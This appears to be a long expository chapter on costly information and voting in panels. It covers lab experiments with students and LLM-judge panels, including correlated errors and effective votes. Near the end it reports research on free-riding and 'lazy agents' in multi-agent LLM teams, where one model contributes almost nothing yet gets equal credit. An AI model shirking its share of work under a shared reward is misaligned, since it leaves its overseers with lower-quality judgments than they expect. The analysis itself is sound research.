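In the model with mistaken priors, a panel of seven does no better than a panel of three if half of its members vote on hunches. To find out how many people actually vote this way, Elbittar and colleagues ran an experiment with just under 270 students from introductory economics courses in Mexico City.

### Two jars and a price for one ball

In each round, a computer assigned every panel a red jar or a blue jar with equal probability. The red jar held eight red balls and four blue ones, and the blue jar held the reverse. The panel had to decide which jar it had. Before voting, each member could pay to see the colour of one ball, which amounts to a signal with s = 2/3. The price was a random whole number from 1 to 100 points, drawn separately for each member and shown only to her. A correct decision earned every member 1,000 points, so c ranged from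 0.001 to 0.1. Members could not talk to each other. Each voted for red or blue, or abstained by casting a blank ballot.

Each student played 25 rounds with one panel size (three or seven) and one voting rule (majority or unanimity), and the computer formed new panels after every round. Under the unanimity rule, the panel chose A unless every vote cast was for B. The predictions in the table are for members without hunches. Some are ranges because the unanimity rule has more than one equilibrium.

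| | Majority, three members | Majority, seven members | Unanimity, three members | Unanimity, seven members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share investigating | 56% | 39% | 44–46% | 22–25% |
| Observed share investigating | 33% | 33% | 27% | 27% |
| Share of uninformed members who voted | 75% | 61% | 64% | 55% |
| Predicted accuracy | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63–0.64 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Observed accuracy | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

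Under majority rule, members who paid for a signal voted with it at least 93% of the time. Most uninformed members also voted, although in theory they should all abstain under this rule.

We can estimate how much uninformed votes lowered accuracy by putting the observed choices into the voting formula. This gives an accuracy of about 0.58 for three members and 0.62 for seven, close to what the panels achieved. If the uninformed members had all cast blank ballots and nothing else had changed, accuracy would have been about 0.62 for three members and 0.69 for seven. Uninformed voting therefore lowered accuracy more on the larger panels.

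Members of the small panels also investigated much less than was in their own interest. Given how their colleagues actually voted, the cutoff formula for panels with biased members implies that a member who wanted only to maximise her own points should have paid up to about 76 points to investigate on a panel of three and 45 on a panel of seven, and so investigated about 76% and 45% of the time. This calculation already allows for free-riding, so free-riding cannot explain why only 33% investigated on panels of three.

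The percentages are identical at the two sizes, but their standard errors are 5 and 6 percentage points, so they don't establish that panel size had no effect. The data are compatible with a fall of ten points, though hard to reconcile with the 17-point fall that the theory predicts. The difference in accuracy between 0.60 and 0.63 is also well within the range of chance.

Under unanimity, members partly adjusted to the rule, as strategic voters should. About 15% of those whose signal favoured A abstained, whereas almost nobody with a signal abstained under majority rule. Uninformed members voted for B more often than for A, but 29% of them on panels of three and 20% on panels of seven still voted for A, which does not happen in any equilibrium without hunches. One such vote was enough to settle the decision, and if members chose independently, about two thirds of the panels of seven had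 at least one.

### How many members were biased

Elbittar and colleagues then used the students' choices to estimate b, the share of members with a private biased prior. They assumed that:

1. Each student is either biased or unbiased throughout the session.
2. A biased student gets a new hunch every round, equally likely to favour either answer. The hunch is strong enough that she intends to vote on it without investigating.
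3. An unbiased student investigates as often as the equilibrium predicts, given the share of biased students. If she investigates, she intends to vote with her signal. If she doesn't, she intends to abstain, or under unanimity to choose at random between abstaining and voting for B.
4. Every student sometimes makes a random mistake. She then investigates with probability 1/2 and, whatever she has seen, votes for A, votes for B or abstains with equal probability.

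The researchers chose the values of b and the mistake rate that made the observed choices most likely. For each student, they also calculated how much better one type explained her choices over 25 rounds than the other did, and assigned her to the better-fitting type if the ratio was at least 20 to 1.

| | Majority, three members | Majority, seven members | Unanimity, three members | Unanimity, seven members |
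|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share biased | 41% | 45% | 41% | 10% |
| Estimated share of random choices | 24% | 24% | 25% | 22% |
| Students classified as biased | 53% | 40% | 41% | 21% |

Almost all the students (96%) could be classified, so most people behaved consistently in one way or the other. On average, the biased students under majority rule voted equally often for each colour and were right about half of the time, as expected if their hunches were worthless. A few nearly always voted for the same colour, which looks more like a fixed preference than a series of hunches.

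The figure of about 40% is less settled than the agreement between three of the estimates suggests. Elbittar and colleagues report that 40% of all students were classified as biased, but this average combines 53% in one group with 21% in another. They suspect that the low estimate for unanimous panels of seven is misleading. Theory predicts so little investigation on these panels that the estimation can explain the observed rate of 27% only by classifying almost everyone as unbiased. Investigating too often costs very little on such a panel, so the students may also have been careless.

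The assumption about mistakes also fits the data badly. If nearly a quarter of choices were random in the way described, informed members on majority panels of three would vote against their signal about 9% of the time. They did so only 3% or 4% of the time. The students were much more careful with evidence they had paid for than the estimated mistake rate implies. That rate probably includes other behaviour that the two types don't capture.

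Bias also does not explain all of the missing investigation. If the 41% of members on majority panels of three who were biased never investigated, the other 59% must have investigated 56% of the time to produce the overall rate of 33%. That is still below the 76% that would have been worthwhile. On panels of seven, the same assumption implies that unbiased members investigated about 60% of the time, more than the 45% that would have been worthwhile. The fitted model also leaves part of the shortfall unexplained, since it predicts that 45% of all members investigate on majority panels of three, compared with the observed 33%.

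The estimate also measures behaviour rather than belief, because Elbittar and colleagues inferred the hunches from votes cast without evidence, and a student might cast such a vote for some other reason. The estimation also didn't use the costs that individual students faced. The data show most directly that roughly two in five students usually voted without investigating.

### Other explanations for uninformed votes

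In earlier experiments by Marco Battaglini, Rebecca Morton and Thomas Palfrey, uninformed voters nearly always abstained when the two answers were equally likely. Any theory of the votes in Mexico City therefore has to explain why people behaved differently there. Elbittar and colleagues consider several theories and reject them all.

Perhaps members ignored the information about the right answer in their colleagues' votes. Economists call people who do this "cursed". A cursed member who hasn't investigated sees no harm in voting, because she doesn't realise that her vote might cancel a better one. But she also doesn't realise that her colleagues may already have investigated, so she is keener to investigate than a member who isn't cursed. On majority-rule panels of three cursed members, 76% of members would investigate. Cursed members would also have voted when uninformed in the earlier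 experiments, but hardly anyone did.

Unbiased members on these panels should also have investigated about 76% of the time, so comparing that figure with the observed 33% doesn't settle the matter. The behaviour of individuals is better evidence. The students who voted without information were the least likely to investigate, and nearly 40% of participants never bought a signal yet always voted. If misunderstanding other people's votes fully explained this behaviour, these students should have been the most eager to buy signals.

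Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one welcomes an equal gain, would lead members to investigate less, because paying for a signal is a certain loss with an uncertain benefit. But it would give them no reason to vote when uninformed, and might make them even more inclined to abstain for fear of spoiling a good decision. It also seems unlikely to explain why many of these students declined to pay a handful of points to improve their odds of winning 1,000.

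A third theory is that people reason only a few steps ahead. Level-0 members do not think strategically, level-1 members respond to level-0 members, and so on. The predictions depend on the assumption about level 0. If level-0 members choose at random, they often vote against signals they have paid for, which the students rarely did. If they never investigate and vote or abstain at random, they resemble the biased students. But under that second assumption, level-1 members would investigate about 74% of the time on a majority panel of three and vote at random when they had not investigated, whereas unbiased students who had not investigated tended to abstain. It is also unclear why such people did not turn up in the earlier experiments.

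People may also enjoy voting or consider it a duty. Elbittar and colleagues allowed for this by having members abstain with a blank ballot, so that everyone took part in the vote. They argue that a member with a sense of duty towards the group would not cast a vote that harms it, and that someone who enjoys being on the winning side would have more reason to investigate. A person who votes simply to express an opinion must have one, so this explanation also depends on hunches.

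This last group of explanations is the hardest to dismiss. Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro, in *The Case for Nil Votes*, start from the idea that voters differ in which actions they consider legitimate. In their pen-and-paper experiment, adding an explicit "nil vote" to the ballot reduced the number of uninformed votes, whether voting was compulsory or voluntary. So some uninformed votes come from reluctance to abstain rather than confidence in a guess. The blank ballot in Mexico City should have removed part of that reluctance, but we don't know how much remained.

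Großer and Seebauer (2013), in *The curse of uninformed voting*, suggest that uninformed members may also vote to hide their free-riding. When signals cost money, colleagues may take an abstainer for a free-rider, but they can't tell from a vote whether the voter bought a signal. This would explain why uninformed people abstained in experiments where the researchers handed out the signals, since nobody could be blamed for lacking one. In Mexico City, however, panels were anonymous and changed every round, so members had little reason to fear being thought lazy.

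Elbittar and colleagues instead point to the quality of the signals. In the earlier experiments the signals were always right, so even biased members had reason to defer to informed colleagues. In Mexico City the signals were wrong one time in three, and members couldn't tell whether anyone had bought one. Both accounts fit the difference between the experiments. To tell them apart, a researcher could ask members before the vote what probability they gave to each jar. Members with hunches would give answers well away from one half, and those who merely disliked abstaining would not.

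Elbittar and colleagues ask whether each theory on its own can explain both the low investigation and the uninformed voting. Testing combinations of theories would also help, because a student who dislikes both spending points and abstaining would show both behaviours without having any hunch.

### Compulsory votes and shared evidence

Other experiments change the voting rules or what members know about each other. When signals are free, people have often behaved much as theory predicts. *Compulsory versus Voluntary Voting* (Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim, 2014) tests two theoretical predictions, that people who must vote will sometimes do best to vote against their own signal and that people who can abstain will not. Participants' behaviour strongly supported both.

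Großer and Seebauer made the same comparison with signals that participants had to buy, using majority rule and groups of three or seven. In theory, compulsory voting can increase investigation, especially in small groups, because a member who investigates also avoids casting a random vote. Participants did buy signals more often when voting was compulsory.

The extra signals only partly offset the harm from random votes. Uninformed voting was also common when participants were free to abstain, and groups earned poor returns whether or not they could abstain. Großer and Seebauer worked independently, with participants in Germany, so the uninformed voting in the Mexican data is not peculiar to one student population.

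Bandyopadhyay, Deb and colleagues (2024), in *The Swing Voter's Curse Revisited*, asked whether it helps members to see who is informed. They recruited 315 students in Birmingham, who voted in groups of three and nine. Every member received a signal and chose its quality. The better signal was right 90% of the time. The cheaper one was right 51%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the round, and saved the member £3. A correct group decision was worth £10 to each member. The researchers paid everyone for one round picked at random.

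The students saw different things before voting:

- In the first version, members saw only their own signal.
- In the second, they also saw which kind of signal each colleague had chosen.
- In the third, they saw the colleagues' signals themselves.
- In the fourth, each member decided what to tell the others, and could lie or say nothing.

Knowing who was well informed changed little. Members chose the better signal 38% of the time in the first version and 39% in the second, and accuracy and earnings did not differ significantly. Seeing the signals themselves raised earnings by 16–17% over the first version, even though fewer members paid for the better signal. The result was much the same when members chose what to reveal. Few lied, and members with the cheap signal claimed to have the better one only seven times.

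This supports the assumption that members with a common aim will share what they know honestly, on which Koriyama and Szentes's defence of large panels depends. It also shows that pooling information can improve decisions while encouraging free-riding. Members who saw all the signals voted 89% of the time for the colour that most signals indicated, and 83% of the time when their own signal indicated the other colour. Because they used their colleagues' evidence well, they had less need to buy their own.

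Abstention among members with the cheap signal also fell, from 22% in the first version and 28% in the second to 9% in the third. In the first version, 4% of members with the better signal abstained. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues regard abstention as a mistake because even a weak signal contains some information, but their own calculations show that abstaining can make the group more accurate. If one member of a group of three has the better signal and the other two have signals that are right 51% of the time, the group is right 90% of the time when those two abstain and 71% when all three vote. With cheap signals that are right 80% of the time, all three should vote, which raises accuracy from 90% to 93%. Some of the abstention may therefore have been wise, and the benefit of seeing the signals probably came mainly from pooling them.

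### Where the experiments disagree about panel size

Panels of three and seven investigated equally often in Mexico City, but in Birmingham, members of larger groups bought less of the costly information. In one of Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' regressions, the estimated share choosing the better signal is about ten percentage points lower in groups of nine than in groups of three.

The two results may not conflict, because the Mexican data cannot rule out a fall of ten points. Each Mexican student also saw only one panel size, whereas the Birmingham students played in both sizes and could notice the change. But the Birmingham students always played in groups of three before groups of nine, so some of the fall there could reflect experience or tiredness instead of group size.

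Results also seem to differ on whether people investigate less or more than theory predicts. In Mexico, members of three-person panels that decided by majority investigated far less than predicted. In Birmingham, 38% of members bought the better signal when they saw only their own, while equilibrium theory predicts an average of at most 9%. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues report that participants also bought more information than theory predicts in a 2017 experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues that varied group size, cost and signal quality. They add that people in work by Lydia Mechtenberg and Jean-Robert Tyran were more motivated to cast informed votes than expected.

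Much of this could be explained by people responding to incentives in the right direction but more weakly than the theory assumes. They investigate less than predicted when the predicted rate is high, and more when it is close to zero. The four groups in Mexico fit this pattern, with predicted rates from 22% to 56% and observed rates from 27% to 33%. When the predicted rate is zero, as in one of the cases Bhattacharya and colleagues consider, errors can only raise it.

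Several of these researchers allow for such errors with a model in which people choose better options more often, but not always. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues find that it fits their data better than the standard equilibrium, although a version with small errors raises the predicted share choosing the better signal only from zero to 5%. In Mexico City the model fails because it can explain the uninformed votes only if choices are almost completely random, and students who had bought signals didn't vote at random.

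If people respond weakly to incentives, free-riding should harm large panels less than equilibrium theory predicts. The Mexican panels of seven investigated nearly as much as predicted, and the gap between their predicted and observed accuracy came mostly from votes cast without evidence. In very large groups, even a modest amount of careless investigation would produce many signals. None of these experiments used panels of more than nine members, so the claims about large groups are extrapolations.

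### Small stakes, students and strangers

Professional evaluators differ from these participants in several ways, and the differences would not all affect behavior in the same direction. In Mexico City, a correct decision earned 1,000 points, worth 8 pesos or about 67 US cents. On majority panels of three, a student who never investigated earned about 29 points less per round than the best plan would have earned, given how colleagues behaved. That is roughly 50 cents over the whole session, out of average earnings of about $11. Some students may have decided that working out when to buy a signal wasn't worth the trouble.

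In theory only the ratio of cost to benefit matters, so multiplying both by a thousand should change nothing, but people may think harder when the stakes are higher. However, a decision that matters a lot to the people it affects can matter little to the panel. A referee may lose nothing by wrongly accepting a paper, while reading it carefully takes her an afternoon, so her c could be much higher than any in the experiment.

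Nobody in these experiments had any expertise. A computer chose the jar at random, so a hunch about its colour carried no information, and the instructions told students that earlier rounds had no bearing on the current one. An experienced evaluator's hunch may be informative, though she may also trust it too much. We can therefore learn little about professionals from the 40% estimate.

The students in Mexico City were anonymous and constantly reshuffled, which removed most social motives. They could not build a reputation or punish a colleague who did no work. Members of a permanent committee can do both, which could lead them to investigate more. They also have more reason to hide their ignorance, so the motive that Großer and Seebauer describe may be stronger among them than among strangers. Professional panels also often expect every member to give a verdict, which leaves no respectable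 way to abstain.

A laboratory participant decides once whether to buy a signal for a few points, whereas a professional can read a little, see how clear the case is and then decide whether to continue. An experiment by Pëllumb Reshidi and colleagues (2021) comes closer to this. According to Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, it compared collecting evidence all at once with collecting it in stages. Even there, the experimenters set the price of evidence and could see who had paid it, which is rarely possible when investigating takes attention instead of points.

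## Panels of AI graders

The members of a panel can also be language models. A developer with thousands of answers to grade can send each to a model with instructions to reply "correct" or "incorrect". Developers call such a model a judge, and many combine the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. In the experiments with jars, each signal was a separate draw, but judges all read the same text and may have learned from much of the same data.

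### Why developers use several judges

Verga and colleagues argued for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). According to *LLM-FACETS* (2026), they found that a varied panel of smaller models outperformed a single leading model on several datasets, at as little as one seventh of the cost. The idea is that models from different developers make different mistakes, so a vote can correct many of them.

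*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) has GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 vote on whether answers pass a series of checks. Gemini is the strictest, and the pairs disagree often enough that the researchers conclude none of the three is redundant. But disagreement is weak evidence of independence, because a strict judge and a lenient one can disagree often and still miss the same mistakes.

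Some developers cite Condorcet's theorem directly. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) does so for a vote among three classifiers that sort the speakers at city council meetings. Their individual accuracies are 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7%. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right 94.3% of the time, 7.6 percentage points more often than the best classifier. It is actually right 87.7% of the time, a gain of one point. The paper acknowledges that the errors are not independent, since all three classifiers use the same model and differ only in their input.

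### Correlated errors and the effective number of votes

Two judges' errors are correlated if one is more likely to be wrong on an item when the other is wrong too. To measure this, we can record each verdict as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The correlation between the two judges' records, φ, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items.

Suppose two judges are each wrong on a third of items. If the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0, both are wrong on 11% of items. If φ is 0.39, both are wrong on 20%, and when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 59% of the time. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes such correlations to shared training data and ways of failing, similar architectures, and reused prompts.

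The effective number of votes expresses this correlation as a panel size. The derivation has four steps:

1. If a judge is wrong with probability r, the variance of its record is v = r(1 − r).
2. If k such judges err independently, the share of them that is wrong on an item has variance v/k.
3. If each pair of judges has correlation φ, each pair's covariance is φv. The variance of the share then becomes (v/k) × [1 + (k − 1)φ].
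4. A panel of m independent judges would have variance v/m. Setting this equal to the variance in step 3 gives the effective number of votes:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The survey statistician Leslie Kish published this formula in 1965. All k votes count in full if φ is 0, but if φ is positive, the effective number of votes can never exceed 1/φ, however many judges join. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the same point in terms of variance, which levels off above zero as the panel grows.

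The formula also applies to people. Among the reviewers for whom one submission in five is misleading, φ is 0.22, so a panel of them has at most 4.5 effective votes, however large it is.

### Nine judges with about two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

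Over 1,000 items, the nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives the panel 2.18 effective votes. A panel of five of these judges would have 1.96 on average, and at this correlation a panel of any size would have at most about 2.6. The majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

Kohli estimated how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for items on which people disagreed little, moderately or a lot, and then simulated a panel whose judges made these mistakes independently. The simulated panel was 94% accurate, 22 percentage points above the real panel. This is higher than the 85.5% that Condorcet's formula gives for nine members with s = 2/3, because there are three labels and the wrong votes can split between two of them.

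The judges tended to err on the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. So a developer who treats a unanimous verdict as certain will accept many wrong answers.

Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), a task of choosing between two possible explanations (AlphaNLI), and a task of choosing the better of two responses (RewardBench).

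| Task | Average φ | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main task) | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the output more random hardly changed the result on the main task. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised φ to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes did little better than a simple majority. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction, even when they used the correct answers to set the weights.

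The comparison with the best judge needs some care, because nobody can identify the best judge without knowing the right answers for some items. The average judge was right 67.5% of the time on the main task, so the panel was on average 4.5 points more accurate than a randomly chosen judge. This gain reconciles the result with that of Verga and colleagues, who, according to Kohli, compared their panels with the average judge.

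### What the measurements leave out

Kohli counts the annotators' most common label as the right answer, but on some items its lead was small. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which annotators disagreed most. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the "right" label. Ambiguity does not explain everything, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

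Kohli also estimates that human panels have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the judges. This comparison favours people. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels for each item at random from the pooled human labels, rather than observing real panels, so the simulated annotators were independent of each other on any given item. The same people also set the standard of correctness, so if most of them misread a sentence in the same way, their answer counts as right and the mistake is not counted as a correlated error.

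The effective number of votes describes the variance of an average, which does not determine how often a majority is right. Take nine judges that are each right two times in three, with φ = 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes. If all nine give identical verdicts on 39% of items and err independently on the rest, the majority is right 78% of the time. If the correlation instead arises because items vary gradually in difficulty, following a beta distribution, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

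The accuracy of a panel's majority vote depends on how often an item misleads more than half of the judges. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives this for a statistical model in which one hidden factor affects every judge's errors. In that model, as the panel grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that the factor makes a typical judge more likely to be wrong than right.

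*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested the version with gradually varying difficulty on panels of repeated samples from one model. On two sets of pairwise comparisons, that version predicted the panels' accuracy with median errors of 0.8 and 0.4 percentage points, compared with 7.8 and 9.3 for the formula for independent votes. On LLMBar, a set of comparisons designed to mislead judges, φ ranged from 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and from 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. With the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy was 46.3% for one vote, 47.5% for three and 48.2% for five. Asking one model the same question several times therefore provides almost no new information.

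### Larger panels and different members

Adding many more models does not help much either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) assembled 32 judges for the same three sentence tasks and found 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, no more than Kohli's nine had. Measured by how well their votes reproduced the range of human opinion on each item, the 32 judges were worth 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people. A measure of how varied the judges' errors were gave 4.2 to 6.5. The number of people a panel is worth therefore depends on its purpose, but the lowest figure, about two, is the relevant one for right-or-wrong decisions by vote.

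*RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third among 13 judges, and little benefit from using more than three. These figures are comparable with Kohli's only if they measure correlation between errors, because accurate judges' scores would be correlated anyway. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of several judges did not reliably beat the best single judge on any of seven datasets, even with more capable models. On 83 items that a judge called Jev had confidently got wrong, the median of three other models was the same wrong answer 82 times.

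Discussion may increase the overlap. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.56 to 0.85 in teams of models that debate, compared with 0.02 to 0.35 in published data on human groups. The Ringelmann effect is the classic finding that people achieve less per person in larger groups, but the paper does not claim that the models put in less effort.

Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce correlation in Kohli's panel. Two judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to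 fail on the same hard items.

A weaker judge can be more useful than a strong one if it makes different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time, but two of them always agree. Those two decide every vote, so the panel is also right 80% of the time. If a judge that is right only 70% of the time replaces one of the two, and all three now err independently, the panel's accuracy rises to 86.4%. Any replacement that errs independently and is right more than half the time would raise the panel's accuracy above 80%.

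Li and colleagues found this effect in real panels. They compared every possible panel of five or seven judges from their pool with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges. In every case, some other panel was more accurate and made more varied errors. Replacing at most two members raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the errors 25% to 56% more varied by their measure. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between fifteenth and thirty-second. These gains are small and may be smaller on new items, because Li and colleagues measured them on the same items they had used to choose the panels.

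Adding weaker judges can also reduce accuracy, as when two reviewers who are right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) describes earlier research in which complementary models improved a group's answers and a gap in accuracy between models made them worse. Kohli's panel had nine judges, and for six of them, removing that judge alone would have improved the panel's accuracy, by up to 1.3 points.

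Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, turn this into a rule for when to stop adding judges. An operator first gets correct answers for a small sample. Judges that improve predictions on the whole sample join the panel, and judges that help only on one kind of item grade only that kind. The operator leaves out any judge whose contribution, net of its cost, falls below a threshold. Some of the judges are programs that run tests. The table compares this rule with the best single judge and with the full panel.

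| Task | Best single judge | All judges | Judges chosen by the rule | Average number used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons designed to mislead (LLMBar) | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 |
| Code that may pass only the public tests (MBPP) | 97.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% | 1.7 |
| Everyday preferences (Arena100K) | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.7 |

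One judge is enough for everyday preferences, while using all the judges works best in mathematics. The large gain on LLMBar depends on knowing which type of trap an item contains. The dataset provides this information, but an operator grading new work usually would not have it.

Some panels have also clearly beaten their best member. *GPBam* (2026) cites a study of German exam scripts in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The largest gain came when the models received the full grading material. Models marking an essay on a scale can make small errors that cancel out, which may help explain why the results differ from those on Kohli's tasks.

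### A leaning that all judges share

In the model with private biased priors, hunches favoured A as often as B, so the votes based on them partly cancelled out. If all judges lean towards the same answer, their votes do not cancel out, so adding judges makes that answer more likely to win.

Suppose A and B are equally likely to be right, but every judge behaves as if A had a prior of 0.7. Their evidence varies in strength, and they still vote for B when the evidence for it is strong enough. Each judge might then vote for A 92% of the time when A is right and 71% of the time when B is right. A single judge is right 60% of the time, but a majority of nine is right only 54% of the time, even if their errors are independent given the true answer, because the panel chooses A in nearly every case.

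An operator who knows that the judges lean toward A can correct for this by choosing A only if at least eight of the nine vote for it, which raises accuracy to 81%. To detect the lean, the operator needs a sample of items with known answers, because they cannot tell from the votes alone whether A is often right or the judges merely favor it.

Kohli's results contain a possible example. The judges answered "contradiction" on 26 (51%) of the 51 items that they all got wrong. That is not far above the roughly 42% expected if the panel's mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong labels, since "contradiction" was one of two wrong labels on 83.5% of all items. The leaning toward "contradiction" is clearer on items where the second sentence was neither implied nor contradicted. There the judges wrongly saw a contradiction in 14 cases and an implication in at most seven.

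Even if this leaning is real, it explains little of the 22-point gap. Kohli's simulated judges had the same tendency to confuse particular labels as the real ones, so the 94% prediction already accounts for it. The correlation also remains among items with the same correct label, where the panel has between 1.85 and 2.40 effective votes. Most of the shared errors therefore seem to come from particular items that mislead many judges, as a faulty summary would mislead reviewers, rather than from a general preference for one label.

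It is also unclear whether a judge that answers "contradiction" too often has a mistaken prior or misreads the sentences. Telling the judges how common each label is would help distinguish these explanations, since it should correct a mistaken prior but not a misreading.

Judges can also be biased by which model wrote an answer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers written by other models from those families. Judges supported answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more than judges from other families did. The effect remained after controls for answer quality, including human verdicts on some of the pairs. Familiarity may be part of the reason, because text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by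 61%.

A balanced panel can offset some of this bias because each family favours different answers, but it could not offset a bias shared by all the judges. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel that weighted all families equally. They tested older open-weight models, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

### When an AI grader can free-ride

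Correlated errors do not show that judges are free-riding, because a judge may read every item as carefully as it can and still make the same mistakes as the others. A judge can free-ride in the sense used for human panels only if its reward depends on the panel's decision and it bears its own cost of investigating. The table shows the four possible combinations.

| How the operator treats the judge | Reward shared with the panel | Cost of its own | Can it free-ride? |
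|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts it and pays for all computing | No | No | No |
| Trains it on its own accuracy, less its computing cost | No | Yes | No, but it may investigate too little |
| Trains it on the panel's accuracy, with free computing | Yes | No | No, since it saves nothing by skipping |
| Trains it on the panel's accuracy, less its own computing cost | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the judges discussed so far belong in the first row, because the operator decides how much computing to use and nothing a judge does on one item changes its reward. If an operator adds judges and gives each less computing, each may investigate less, but this results from dividing the budget, as described earlier, rather than from free-riding.

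The second and fourth rows show why the shared reward matters. In the earlier example of a five-member panel with s = 2/3 and a reading cost of 0.05, a judge trained on its own accuracy gains 0.167 by reading, whatever the panel's size, so it should always read. A judge trained on the panel's accuracy is in the same position as the five reviewers, each of whom reads only 38% of the time if those who have not read can abstain.

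Training need not lead to this equilibrium. Judges that play the same game many times might settle into fixed roles, with three reading and two abstaining. If one model fills all five seats and the training maximises their combined reward, each judge is rewarded for its reading's value to the whole panel and gains nothing by free-riding. Separate companies that check AI computations, by contrast, have a shared interest but each pays for its own checks, so they can gain by free-riding.

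Researchers have described behaviour that looks like free-riding but may have other causes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding as a common failure in teams of models trained on a shared reward, where one member contributes almost nothing but receives equal credit. That member may have received too little feedback on its own contribution. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) traces a similar problem of "lazy agents" to how a particular training method calculates its loss, an explanation that involves no private cost of effort.

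*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "cognitive loafing" for models that reason less independently when told what their peers think. This behavior is closer to conformity than to free-riding, since the models save nothing by agreeing. A researcher could separate the two by changing the price of investigating while keeping the information about peers the same. Free-riding should increase with the price, while conformity should not change.

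### The nearest experiments

No published experiment appears to have let language models on a panel buy a signal before voting. Researchers could easily repeat the jar experiment with language models, giving each model a private price for one ball and comparing panels of three and seven.

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), each model receives private evidence and votes before and after a discussion, but the evidence is free. The closest results on private costs come from games in which models contribute money to a common goal.

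In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone lost their savings with a known probability. An equal share of the target was 20 units per player, and contributing that much was better for the group than contributing nothing only if the risk of loss was above one half.

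Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five developers, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20 and Claude Haiku 4.5. When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when there was no risk, even though this only reduced their own winnings. Several could correctly identify which choice paid more, but this hardly changed what they did. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk.

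If judges behaved like this on a panel, they would investigate more than theory predicts when investigating is not worth their while, as the students in Birmingham did. But the game's target suggests an obvious fair contribution, and the original prompt contained two hints at an equal split. A judge deciding whether to investigate before voting has no such guide. The models in the game also had not been trained on its payoffs.

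Selection by payoff could produce more selfish behaviour. Huynh and colleagues calculated what would happen if players copied those who earned more. In a population of six, the model that contributed least came to dominate, and groups reached the target less often. In larger populations with randomly mixed groups, a model that contributed exactly its share did best at moderate and high risk. An operator who repeatedly kept the highest-earning members of a single panel might therefore select free-riders.

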